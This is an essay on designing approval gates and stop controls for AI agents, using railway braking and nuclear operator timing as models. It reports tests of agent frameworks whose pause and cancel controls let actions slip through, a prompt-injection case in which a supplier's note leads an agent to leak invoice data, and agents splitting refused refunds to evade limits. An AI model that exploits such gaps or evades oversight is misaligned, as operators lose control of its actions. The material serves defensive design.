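If deceleration is steady, the maximum speed on the curve in the first step is the square root of 2 × deceleration × distance. A train that reliably slows by half a metre per second every second can be travelling at up to about 32 metres per second, or 114 kilometres an hour, when it is 1,000 metres from the target and still stop in time. At 4,000 metres, it can be travelling twice as fast.

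In the agency's example, a high-speed train running at 300 kilometres an hour down a gentle slope needs 7,513 metres to stop. The train covers 750 metres during the driver's nine seconds and 333 metres during the further four seconds. The brakes and the allowances around them account for the other 6,430 metres or so. A driver with instant reactions would shorten the total by only about 14 per cent.

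A slower train can need more room to stop than a faster one. In the agency's examples, a freight train at 100 kilometres an hour needs 2,189 metres and a passenger train at 160 needs 2,107, because the freight train's brakes take much longer to build up force. Before ETCS, railways placed signals to suit the preferred type of train on the line and made trains with weaker brakes run more slowly. With ETCS, each train keeps its speed and starts braking at the point its own brakes require.

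Much of the margin in ETCS depends on how reliable the brakes are. The braking curve uses a deceleration that the train will achieve with a chosen level of confidence. In the high-speed example, the brakes have a one-in-a-billion chance of doing worse than this on dry rails, and a further correction allows for wet rails. The track manager chooses the confidence level, and the train operator must supply the evidence about the brakes.

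Such a margin reduces capacity, because trains that start braking earlier have to run further apart. AŽD's *ETCS Braking curves* (2024), a presentation from a Czech signalling firm, argues that the calculation could drop two assumptions, one about the train's speed and the other about how long the brakes take to build up. The calculation is also still changing in other ways. The European Railway Agency's *ERA Braking curves tool handbook* (2024) follows version 4.0.0 of the ETCS specification, while the 2020 introduction describes an earlier one.

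Some older systems react only after the train has passed a red signal. The agency compares them to a parachute that opens too close to the ground. An alert that fires when a shop's refunds exceed the most it can afford to lose has the same defect, because the agent keeps paying refunds while somebody responds. The alert threshold has to be below that limit by the amount the agent can pay out before it stops.

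ETCS also shows how a stop control can serve as an approval gate. The train has permission to travel only to a certain point, and the trackside equipment normally extends that permission well before the train gets there. If no extension comes, the computer stops the train before that point. A missing extension therefore has the same effect as a refusal, but the train doesn't normally have to stop and wait for approval. This works only because the computer starts braking early enough.

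### Giving credit to an operator

Nuclear engineers "credit" a manual action when their safety analysis relies on somebody performing it. To credit an action under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance, NRC (2016), the applicant must show that operators have more time than they need and can perform the action correctly and reliably in the time available. Having the right control in the control room is not sufficient.

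The applicant first works out the time available from how the plant would respond to the fault. To estimate the time required, it breaks the operators' response into steps, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure, checking a valve and starting a pump. People who took no part in the estimate then check it. Finally, operating crews run through the event on a plant simulator. Their average time must not exceed the estimate, and every crew must finish within the time available with the margin included.

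One way to choose the margin, according to the guidance, is to use the longest time needed to recover from any single credible mistake. If the mistake with the slowest recovery is starting the wrong pump, and an operator needs four minutes to notice and correct it, the margin is four minutes. If the operators can't meet the requirement, the NRC wants the applicant to consider automation.

NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a guide to actions that operators take outside the control room during a fire, distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, so an operator who succeeds once in three attempts has shown that it is feasible. It is reliable if different crews can repeat it with a high success rate under varying conditions. Operators tend to do better in a rehearsal than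 in a real fire, where they may meet a locked door, a stiff handwheel or smoke, and where breathing apparatus slows some people down.

The fire guide also separates reactive actions, which the operator takes after diagnosing what has gone wrong, from preventive ones, which the operator takes as soon as there is a fire, without further diagnosis. Deciding in advance what to do can therefore save time, but the operator will sometimes act unnecessarily.

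American and British nuclear regulators both use a 30-minute threshold, but they apply it to different quantities. The NRC looks more closely at an action when the gap between the time available and the time required is under 30 minutes. *Early initiation of safety systems*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), quotes the principle that safety systems should start automatically, without needing human intervention, for fast-acting faults, typically those that take less than 30 minutes. Operators should also be unable to switch off a safety system that has started automatically. ONR is consulting on a new edition of its principles, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026).

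The British rule is easier to apply because it doesn't require estimates of how fast people act, but it can rule out a manual action that a well-drilled crew would complete in five minutes. The American method allows for such a crew but depends on accurate estimates, which don't always transfer from one control room to another. The current US standard is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019). The NRC cautioned that the response times in the 1994 edition came from analogue controls and might not hold for newer ones.

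Chemical plants and refineries have the same problem with alarms. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, advises setting alarm levels so that operators have time to complete a defined response before the situation gets worse. One American nuclear plant set a water tank's low-level alarm on this principle. According to the NRC, the alarm had to leave time for more than ten manual steps as well as automatic valve movements.

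An earlier alarm gives people more time, but it also goes off more often when nothing is wrong. For the tank with the open valve, an alarm after one minute instead of four would give the operator nine minutes before the overflow. It might also sound every time someone filled the tank quickly.

Engineers in different industries measure the available time from different moments. The fire guide starts at the operator's cue to act. PTQ (2025), a refining trade magazine, starts "process safety time" at the original failure and separately counts the time from the trip's set point to the accident. Combining the time to harm from one definition with the response time from the other may leave out the delay before the alarm, which can be most of the total.

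### What the refund agent pays out before it stops

Suppose a fault makes every refund bad from a certain moment on, and the shop's agent keeps issuing two 50-dollar refunds a second. An alert reaches the clerk after 30 seconds, the clerk takes 60 seconds to decide, and the agent takes 35 seconds to stop, which covers sending the command and finishing the refunds already under way. In those 125 seconds, the agent pays out 250 bad refunds, worth 12,500 dollars.

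Even if the clerk decided instantly, the loss would still be 6,500 dollars, because the agent makes payments during the 65 seconds that fall before and after the decision.

Whether a loss of 12,500 dollars is too much depends on how much the shop can afford to lose. If the limit is 10,000 dollars, then at 100 dollars a second the time to harm is 100 seconds, and the stop comes 25 seconds too late. The clerk has 70 seconds from the alert but needs 95, which is the same shortfall.

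More generally, the loss is the number of refunds per second, times the value of each, times the seconds until payments stop, times the share of the money the shop never gets back. The table changes one thing at a time. In the last column, the clerk is on the telephone and takes 180 seconds to decide instead of 60.

| Arrangement | Loss with a 60-second decision | Loss with a 180-second decision |
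|---|---|---|
| As described | $12,500 | $24,500 |
| Ten refunds a second | $62,500 | $122,500 |
| One refund a second | $6,250 | $12,250 |
| Shop recovers half the money | $6,250 | $12,250 |
| A program stops the agent at the alert | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Agent must wait for renewal after every $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Either slowing the agent or recovering half the money brings the loss under 10,000 dollars if the clerk decides in 60 seconds, but not if the clerk takes 180. The 60 seconds is an assumption, and the shop would have to test it on its own staff before relying on it. To stay within 10,000 dollars, the agent could issue no more than about 96 refunds a minute when the decision takes 60 seconds, or about 49 when it takes 180.

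The rate can also affect how soon the alert comes. If the alert fires at the sixtieth bad refund, an agent that issues two a second triggers it after 30 seconds, but an agent that issues one a second takes a full minute. The slower agent then pays out 155 bad refunds before it stops, rather than the 125 it would pay out if the alert came after 30 seconds, and the loss is 7,750 dollars. Slowing the agent reduces only what the shop loses after the alert.

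The automatic stop works just as well when the clerk is slow, because nobody has to decide. But it will sometimes stop the agent for a harmless surge of refunds after a holiday. A clerk told to press stop at every alert and investigate later would do nearly as well, as long as the clerk is at the desk. This is the preventive action described in the fire guide.

The 5,000-dollar allowance works like the train's permission to travel. The agent can spend that much and then has to wait for the clerk to renew it, so a slow answer delays good refunds but doesn't add to the loss. The loss stays within 5,000 dollars only if the clerk spots the trouble at the first renewal, because each careless renewal puts another 5,000 dollars at risk. At the normal rate the agent uses up its allowance every 50 seconds, which is too quick for anyone to read a hundred refunds. The clerk would need a summary, such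 as how many of them match a paid order. A larger allowance means fewer interruptions, but one above 12,500 dollars adds no protection if the clerk is prompt, because the clerk would have stopped the agent by then.

A shop should be careful when estimating how much money it will recover. Its past experience probably comes from honest customers who sent back money refunded by mistake. If the fault lets dishonest customers claim refunds for orders they never paid for, they are the least likely to return anything. To keep the loss within 10,000 dollars, the shop has to recover at least a fifth of the money with a prompt clerk and about three-fifths with the slow clerk.

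Some actions do unacceptable harm the first time they go wrong. If the agent could email a customer's records to a stranger, the recoverable share would be zero, because the harm would be complete once the stranger read the first message. No rate limit would let a stop act in time, so the email needs a check before it goes out.

A delay before the commit point can give a stop time to act. The hourly payment file doesn't guarantee enough time, because the agent may decide on a bad refund just before the file leaves, giving the clerk only seconds. Holding every refund for at least five minutes works better. If the alert checks refunds as the agent decides on them, and the stop also freezes those on hold, the prompt clerk freezes payments after 125 seconds and the slow one after 245, both before any bad refund has left the shop. Like any veto window, the hold helps only while someone is watching.

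## Choosing which actions wait for approval

Some harms occur before anyone can stop the system, but requiring approval for every action would halt most automated work. An organisation that runs an agent therefore has to choose which actions need approval.

### Grading the actions

The choice can follow a five-step procedure:

1. List every kind of action that the agent's tools and passwords allow, including those that nobody expects it to take.
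2. Find the commit point of each one.
3. Grade how easily someone can undo the action, and for how long.
4. Grade the loss if the action is wrong.
5. Assign no gate, notice with undo, or a blocking gate.

Notice with undo means that the agent acts and tells a person, who then has a limited time to reverse the action. A veto window does much the same by delaying the commit point. Either suits an action that people can reverse cheaply but might not otherwise notice. A blocking gate suits an action that they can't reverse and whose loss would hurt. The refund shop might grade six of its agent's actions like this:

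| Action | Commit point | Can the shop undo it? | Loss if wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | None | Nothing to undo | Slight | No gate |
| Draft a reply for a clerk to send | None | Yes, by deleting it | Slight | No gate |
| Issue a $50 voucher | The customer spends it | Yes, until then | $50 | Notice with undo |
| Delete a customer's record | The backup expires | Yes, for 30 days | A few hours' work | Notice with undo |
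| Refund a trade customer's bulk order | The bank receives the payment | Only if the customer agrees | $10,000 | Blocking gate |
| Email customer records to an outside address | The message leaves | No | Hard to price | Blocking gate |

The loss in step 4 has to include repeats of the same mistake. One bad 50-dollar refund hardly matters, but hundreds could go out before anyone reacted, so the shop should grade them together. Refunds come too fast for individual approval, so a spending allowance or a five-minute hold suits them better.

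Changing an action is sometimes easier than requiring approval for it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends steering agents towards drafts, dry runs and recycle bins. Deleting a customer's record would need a blocking gate if the shop kept no backup.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* also sorts actions by reversibility and impact, and warns that coarse categories delay safe actions while very fine ones become a burden to maintain. The blocking approval belongs immediately before the step that makes the irreversible call, which is where *Guarded Commits* (2026) puts it. That paper also keeps the decision inside the workflow so that the software can require approval on every path.

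### What triggers a gate

The software has to recognise when an action needs approval. The simplest rule is based on the kind of action, such as "ask before sending money". Staff can test such a rule and predict when it will apply.

Standing rules of this kind reduce interruptions, but they may not decide much in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second left the decisions to a program, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending or deleting.

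The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among people who set rules than among people asked to approve each action. The people who set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, someone had approved 133 at the prompt. The groups' arrangements differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show why people with rules approved more unwanted actions.

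A trigger based on the kind of action also misses harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who knows where the file's contents came from can see the problem.

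Low stated confidence can also trigger a request for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which catalogues approval designs, lists Microsoft's Agent Framework as one product that supports this. The trigger misses mistakes that the agent makes with high confidence. If a database fault marks unpaid orders as paid, the refund agent will probably report high confidence in each bad refund. It seems safest to add a review when confidence is low, but never to skip an otherwise required review because confidence is high.

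A limit on the running total catches what single-action rules miss, such as a refused refund resubmitted in smaller pieces or a long run of small payments. But it triggers approval only after some of the loss has occurred, and it misses a single harmful action that stays below the limit. It also works only for harm that can be added up as a number, so it doesn't work for leaked records.

Random sampling is the only one of these triggers that can find kinds of errors nobody anticipated. An agent or an attacker can't learn to avoid it, and reviewers can use it to estimate how often the agent goes wrong. But it does little to prevent bad actions, because a gate on a random 2 per cent of actions lets 98 per cent of the bad ones through unexamined.

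The shop could use the kind of action as its main trigger, a running total as a backstop, and a small random sample to estimate how many bad actions get past both. Each trigger also adds false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers when most actions are harmless. If one action in 1,000 is bad and a trigger wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones, the clerk reviews about ten good actions for every bad one, even if the trigger catches every bad action.

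### Approving a plan or approving steps

A person can approve an agent's whole plan before it starts, or each consequential step as it comes up. A plan shows what the steps are for and how they fit together, so the reviewer has a better chance of noticing a bad combination of steps. But as Zhu and Cai observe, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch low-level errors. A reviewer could be right to approve "Refund the customers affected by Tuesday's outage" and the agent could still enter the wrong amounts. A request to approve a single refund shows the amount but may not show the reason for it.

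Users of the coding agent Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its requests for single permissions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't show that users catch more errors in plans, because they may reject a safe plan when they want something done differently, whereas most single permissions are for routine commands.

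There is also a middle course between checking an agent's work rarely and checking every step. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes how eight people supervised agents. The participants commonly checked the result and, if it was wrong, looked for the first mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. When checks are rare, the user has to search longer for the mistake and the agent has to repeat more work, but checking every step takes time even when nothing is wrong.

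One model works backwards from the end of a task, estimating the effort of checking and of redoing steps for every possible position of the next check. In one example, an agent has five steps with success rates of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 per cent, so its chance of finishing without a mistake is about 32 per cent. If each check takes the same effort as redoing a step, the model uses a single check for the last two steps.

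In a test with 48 people, checks placed by the model reduced completion time by 13.5 per cent compared with checking only at the end, and 81 per cent preferred them. The test didn't include a version with a check after every step. The model minimises only time and assumes the agent can redo a bad step. If a step can't be undone, the check has to come before it, even if that takes longer.

A person can sensibly approve the plan first and then have the system wait for approval only before steps that pass a commit point. Each later request should show the exact details of the step, the user's original instruction and any earlier steps that bear on it.

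### What a gate is worth

Whether a gate is worth the attention it takes depends on how often it changes the outcome for the better. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this from the machine's side. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action has a value U to the human, which is negative if the action does harm, and switching off is worth zero. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain about U.

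With an error-free reviewer, waiting improves the average result by:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over all the cases that might arise. The first term is the average result when the reviewer allows every good action and refuses every bad one. The second is the average result of the better blanket policy, which is either to allow the action in every case or to ban it in every case. An error-free reviewer does at least as well as either policy, so the difference is never negative.

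Suppose one in 1,000 of the shop's bulk refunds is bad and loses $10,000, while each good one earns $20 worth of goodwill. Allowing them all earns an average of $19.98 in goodwill per request and loses an average of $10 to bad refunds, for a net gain of $9.98. An error-free reviewer keeps the $19.98 and prevents the loss, so the gate is worth $10 per request.

If a good refund earned only 5 dollars, allowing every refund would lose money, and the shop would do better to ban them. The gate would then be worth about 5 dollars a request, because it would let through the good refunds that a ban would have stopped.

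Real reviewers miss bad actions, refuse good ones and take time. When the alternative is to allow everything, the value of a gate per request becomes:

(chance of a bad action × share caught × loss) − (chance of a good action × share refused × its worth) − cost of attention − cost of delay

In an Anthropic test, people reviewing a coding agent's commands caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones overall and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A clerk who caught 13.6 per cent of bad bulk refunds would save the shop 1.36 dollars a request. At 5 per cent, the clerk would save 50 cents, which is exactly what 30 seconds of attention costs at 60 dollars an hour. The shop would then gain nothing from the gate, even before counting delays and wrongful refusals.

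Even a low rate of wrongful refusal matters, because nearly all requests are good. If the fresher clerk refuses 1 per cent of good refunds, the shop loses another 20 cents a request, and the net gain falls from 86 cents to 66. If the clerk refuses about 4.3 per cent, the gain disappears. Delay also reduces the gain. If a refund loses 5 cents of goodwill for every minute it waits, a ten-minute queue costs as much as the clerk's attention.

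Hossain and colleagues measured catches, wrongful refusals and decision times in one study. They gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and collected 960 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. The last column of the table below applies the shop's figures to their results.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests caught | Good requests refused | Median decision | Value per request |
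|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds | $2.56 |
| The exact details as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds | $3.28 |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds | $3.61 |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds | $4.20 |

The more informative screens led to more wrongful refusals and took more time than the short description, but they still save more money overall because each bad refund that gets approved loses so much. If a bad refund lost 1,000 dollars instead of 10,000, all four gates would cost more than they saved. The catch rates are probably too high for ordinary work, since half the requests these volunteers saw were bad, rather than one in 1,000. It is also uncertain whether the last two screens differ in bad requests approved, because the range of plausible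 differences included zero after adjustment.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general result for imperfect reviewers. If the machine's uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is:

σ² × (average rate at which approval becomes likelier as U rises) − |μ| × (chance that the reviewer overrules the machine's best guess)

The first term is large when the machine's uncertainty is high and the reviewer responds to whether the action is good. The second is the loss from overruling the machine at random. The paper's example of a bad reviewer is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have an off switch. The car's goal of driving safely to school is not in doubt, and the toddler's decision to press the switch would have little to do with how well the car was driving.

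Later analyses also weigh the machine's uncertainty against the person's errors. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too certain has less reason to wait for an unreliable human, while one that is too uncertain defers too often to be of much use. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a machine facing an imperfectly rational human leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. All these models assume that the machine is trying to serve the person. If its aims differ, the formula can still show what the gate is worth to the shop, but it gives the machine no reason to respect the gate.

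An average can also hide a rare disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million dollars costs the shop an average of 10 dollars, the same as its bulk refunds, but the loss itself would close the shop. The rule in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) therefore lets the agent proceed only if the expected loss is below a threshold and no higher than the cost of holding back, and the chance of a loss above that threshold is small enough.

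Sometimes it is worth reviewing only some actions of the same kind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an agent whose errors spread because later actions build on earlier ones that nobody checked. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, r the cost of a review, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action and β the strength of the spread. The cost per action is then (1 − a)r + ah(1 + βa).

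If errors don't spread, it is best to review every action when the harm h is greater than the review cost r, and none when it is smaller. If errors spread and h is smaller than r, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed can fall between none and all, at a = (r − h)/(2βh). In the worked example, h is a third of r, and the best policy reviews about a fifth of the actions. The formula treats every reviewed action as harmless, so it overstates the benefit of review when reviewers catch only a small share of errors.

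### How many reviewers the gates need

Suppose the shop grows into a chain with 50 agents, each taking 20 actions an hour, for a total of 1,000. If a tenth of these actions wait for approval and each review takes two minutes, the reviewers have 200 minutes of work every hour. Three reviewers working without a break can supply only 180 minutes, so the chain needs at least four.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items to review, L the time each one needs and C the reviewers' total time. If the chain hires only three people, they can keep up by cutting each review from 120 seconds to 108. The shortage then won't show up as a queue, but the reviews may get worse. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced their time per application. After the promotions, they searched less and granted more patents, and the average validity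 of those patents was lower.

If a review takes two minutes on average, four reviewers can handle 120 requests an hour, but the wait grows sharply before they reach that limit. The table uses the standard queueing formula for requests that arrive at random and reviews that vary in length.

| Requests an hour | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 2 minutes |
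| 110 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| 115 | 96% | 11 minutes |
| 118 | 98% | 29 minutes |

An 18 per cent increase in requests makes the wait almost fifteen times as long, because reviewers can't save up idle minutes for busy periods. If ten extra requests arrive at once, reviewers with room for 20 more an hour clear them in half an hour. Reviewers with room for only two more an hour need five hours, and another burst will probably arrive before they finish.

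Waits are also longer when reviews vary in length. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models people checking AI output, finds that waiting time depends on this variation as well as on how busy the reviewers are. One complicated refund can hold up a line of simple ones, so it may help to send complicated cases to a separate reviewer.

At a blocking gate, a long queue only delays actions, but under notice with undo, the time to reverse an action may run out before anyone reviews it. At 115 requests an hour, a five-minute undo period would usually expire while the notice was still in the queue. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, calls an escalation too slow when the expected wait exceeds the time in which someone can still easily undo the action. If requests arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the framework's options are to add reviewers, narrow the trigger, ban that kind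 of action or refuse by default.

Requiring approval for fewer actions can stop more bad ones, because reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this and finds that the safest escalation rate is below 100 per cent. Suppose a trigger selects a tenth of the chain's actions, and that tenth contains 80 per cent of the bad ones. If reviewers with this lighter load catch 13.6 per cent of the bad actions they see, they stop about 11 per cent of all bad actions. If they had to review everything and their catch rate fell to 5 per cent, they would stop fewer than half as many while doing ten times the work.

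Review is expensive even when it works. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by an executive of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounted for 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Costs this high create strong commercial pressure to remove approval gates.

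### When to relax a gate

Guidance that AI developers, government institutes and academics drew up in Singapore in 2026 favours requiring human decisions according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. The Singapore government's framework for AI agents calls for checkpoints at high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user.

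The larger the loss an action could cause, the more evidence of reliability it needs. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether two AI models would carry out actions that a reviewer had rejected. Neither did so in 100 cases, but the upper limit on each model's failure rate was still 3.7 per cent. That limit might be low enough for vouchers but is far too high for bulk refunds.

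If a clerk catches 13.6 per cent of bad refunds and costs 50 cents a request, the value formula implies that the gate on bulk refunds pays for itself as long as at least about one refund in 2,700 is bad. By a common rule of thumb, n cases in a row without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. The shop would therefore need roughly 8,200 good refunds in a row before it could drop the gate with reasonable confidence.

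Someone has to check that those refunds were good, because the clerk's approvals don't establish it. If one refund in 1,000 is bad, about eight of the 8,200 will be, and a clerk who catches 13.6 per cent of bad refunds has about a one-in-three chance of approving them all. A rule that automatically removes the gate from any action people always approve could therefore reward a clerk for not reading the requests. Better evidence would come from comparing the refunds with bank and order records afterwards, or from slipping known bad requests into the queue.

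The record also has to come from the conditions the agent will face next. A new model, tool or kind of customer can change the error rate, and a series of 50-dollar refunds without errors is poor evidence of how the agent will handle bulk orders. Zhou, Roy and colleagues suggest keeping a running estimate for each step, starting from earlier test results and updating it after each success or failure. They leave open how much weight to give the earlier results, which matters most just after a change, when there is little new evidence.

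The shop could start by removing only part of the gate, holding a random tenth of bulk refunds for approval and releasing the rest. This would cut the clerks' approval work on these refunds by 90 per cent and still show whether the agent was getting worse. The shop should decide beforehand what would make it restore the full gate, such as one confirmed bad refund or a change of model, because once the clerks have moved to other work, the savings will give it a reason to delay.

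## Building gates and stops that hold in agent software

Once the shop has decided that bulk refunds need a clerk's approval, its software has to hold them until a clerk approves. Many developers leave this to an agent framework, a library that carries out the actions specified in a model's output and has built-in controls for pausing, cancelling and timing out a run (one task from start to finish).

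In *Stop Means Stop*, the independent researcher Sajjad Khan tested six widely used frameworks against four promises that these controls appear to make:

1. While a run is paused for approval, none of its actions that need approval takes effect.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. Resuming a paused run does not repeat an action that has already taken effect.
4. After the software reports a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

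An action takes effect when it passes its commit point. No framework formally specifies what its controls are supposed to do, so Khan inferred this from their names and documentation. For instance, LangGraph's documentation says developers can "pause graph execution at specific points", which suggests that the whole run stops.

### What the frameworks let through

Khan wrote small test programs, called probes, to check each framework's promises. The probes contained no language model, because Khan was testing how a framework handles a given set of actions, and a model would have made the results vary. Each action was an entry in a log, which showed when the action happened and how many times. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a broken promise.

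| Framework | Does a neighbouring action run during the pause? | Does resuming repeat an action? | Can an action land after a cancellation? | Can an action land after a timeout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
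| CrewAI | It has no gate to test | Not tested | Yes | The timeout report comes only after the action lands |

The first column shows the most serious failure. Suppose the agent proposes two actions in one step, a $10,000 bulk refund and an email telling the customer the money is coming. The framework runs them in parallel branches. The refund branch pauses for the clerk's approval, but the email branch sends the message. By the time the clerk rejects the refund, the customer may already have read the email.

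A faster clerk would not help, because the neighbouring action finishes in the same step as the pause, before the framework returns control to anyone who could answer the request.

The pause does hold actions that come after it on the same branch. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph and found that none of the 363 actions behind the gate took effect during the pause. Neither did any of the 331 parallel actions in later steps, but all 577 actions running alongside the gate in the same step did. A developer can therefore hold a payment by putting the approval directly in front of it. The pause does not hold other actions in the same step, including the payment itself if it is on a different branch from the approval request.

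The repeated actions have a different cause. When a paused run resumes, LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, as its documentation warns. If the agent pays a refund and then, in the same step, asks for permission to close the customer's account, it pays the refund again when someone approves the closure. The frameworks that passed this test keep a record of completed work.

Cancellation failed in all six frameworks. In the five Python ones, it failed when a tool was running on a separate thread, which the framework could not interrupt. The caller saw that the run had ended, but the tool finished its work anyway. Timeout behavior varied more. OpenAI's toolkit rejects a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, which at least alerts the developer to the problem before anything goes wrong.

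Switching to a workflow engine that records completed actions, so that a run can survive a crash, solves only part of this. When Khan ran the same probes on Temporal, an engine of this kind, it didn't repeat actions, but it still ran a neighbouring action while another awaited approval. Khan didn't count this as a broken promise because Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest that neighbouring actions will wait.

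### How often a live model triggers the leak

The probes show what can happen when a model proposes a consequential action alongside another action in the same step. To see how often models do this, Khan wrote ten tasks and ran each 100 times per model. GPT-4o proposed such a combination in 14 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent.

Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks that had produced the most leaks. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the consequential action took effect while the approval request was still open. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these leaks, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's model for none.

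Every run in which a model proposed the combination leaked. This was almost certain to happen because the test program always put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. The 1,200 runs therefore measure how often models propose such combinations on tasks chosen to encourage them.

On more natural tasks, the models often looked up several things at once but usually made one change at a time. Khan recorded 431 steps in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools on a customer-service benchmark written by other researchers. Of these, 71 included a change, and none combined a change with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o proposed two or more changes together in nine of its 52 steps that included a change, while Claude never did.

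This habit can disappear when a task needs two independent changes. GPT-4o proposed both at once in all 500 runs of tasks such as deploying a program and notifying the team. The shop's agent often has similar tasks, such as refunding a customer and writing to them.

Public bug reports give little idea of how often the leak causes harm. Khan found 13 relevant incidents, of which six involved repeated actions and two involved cancellation. The other five reports were about the missing protection between parallel approvals, but none included a case of an action going out while somebody was deciding. Operators may not notice when this happens, or may blame the tool.

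### A gate outside the framework

A framework could prevent the leak by running actions one at a time, which would make it slower. If it keeps running them side by side, each action needs permission at the point where it takes effect. Khan built a separate program, SoundGate, to give that permission. Before a tool acts, it sends SoundGate the name of the run, a key identifying the action, and a note of whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then works through these rules in order:

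1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If the run has already had an action with this key released, refuse the duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected this action, refuse it again.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only if the answer is "release". The framework still runs the refund and the email side by side, but each branch can now only request release. The shop has to mark the email as needing approval too, or SoundGate will release it at once. The tool's own code should set that mark, because a model that could set it could also exempt its own actions from approval.

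A key such as "refund for order 1234" stays the same if the framework repeats the step, so SoundGate recognises the duplicate. If the software makes a new key for each attempt, SoundGate won't recognise the repeat. If two different refunds share a key, SoundGate refuses the second, which is annoying but doesn't cost the shop any money. If an agent splits a refused refund into smaller ones, they will have new keys, but SoundGate will hold each refund for approval as a new request.

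When Khan sent the actions from the same 1,200 runs through SoundGate, none leaked. A gate that refused everything would get the same result, so Khan also ran 20 customer-service tasks with automatic approval. All 20 changes the agent submitted went ahead. Each check took about a millisecond, in conversations that lasted more than half a minute. A check takes about 7 to 11 milliseconds if SoundGate saves each decision to disk before responding, so that a crash can't erase it.

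The code that connects a Python framework's tools to SoundGate is only 22 lines long. Finding every tool that can change something takes more work, but it is necessary because the repair depends on complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect the voucher tool, vouchers go out unchecked and nobody gets a warning.

The operating system can make that silent failure visible. Khan ran the tools in a confined environment that allowed network connections only to SoundGate. A tool that someone had forgotten to connect then failed with an error the first time it tried to reach the outside world. This restricts only network access. A tool can also affect the world by writing to a shared file that another program reads, and the shop would have to restrict that separately.

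The tools also have to fail closed, so that a SoundGate crash delays refunds instead of releasing them. The shop has to stop other programs from forging the clerk's answer, so SoundGate accepts a decision only with a code made from a secret key. The agent must have no access to that key.

Even five short rules are easy to get wrong. In an early version, a tool could resubmit a held action with the approval mark removed, and SoundGate would release it. If the clerk then approved the original request, SoundGate released the action a second time. Randomised testing exposed the fault, and Khan later proved that the four promises hold in a mathematical model of the corrected rules.

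SoundGate can't recall an action it has released. In some payments, the shop first reserves the money and then takes it. The gate should require approval for the step that the shop can't reverse.

### A stop that reaches the running work

SoundGate can keep a cancelled run from causing new effects, but it doesn't end the work already going on inside the agent. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, sets out what a true stop requires of a harness, which is the whole program around a model, including its permissions, records and display. After the harness accepts a stop:

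- No tool starts, and no new request goes to the model.
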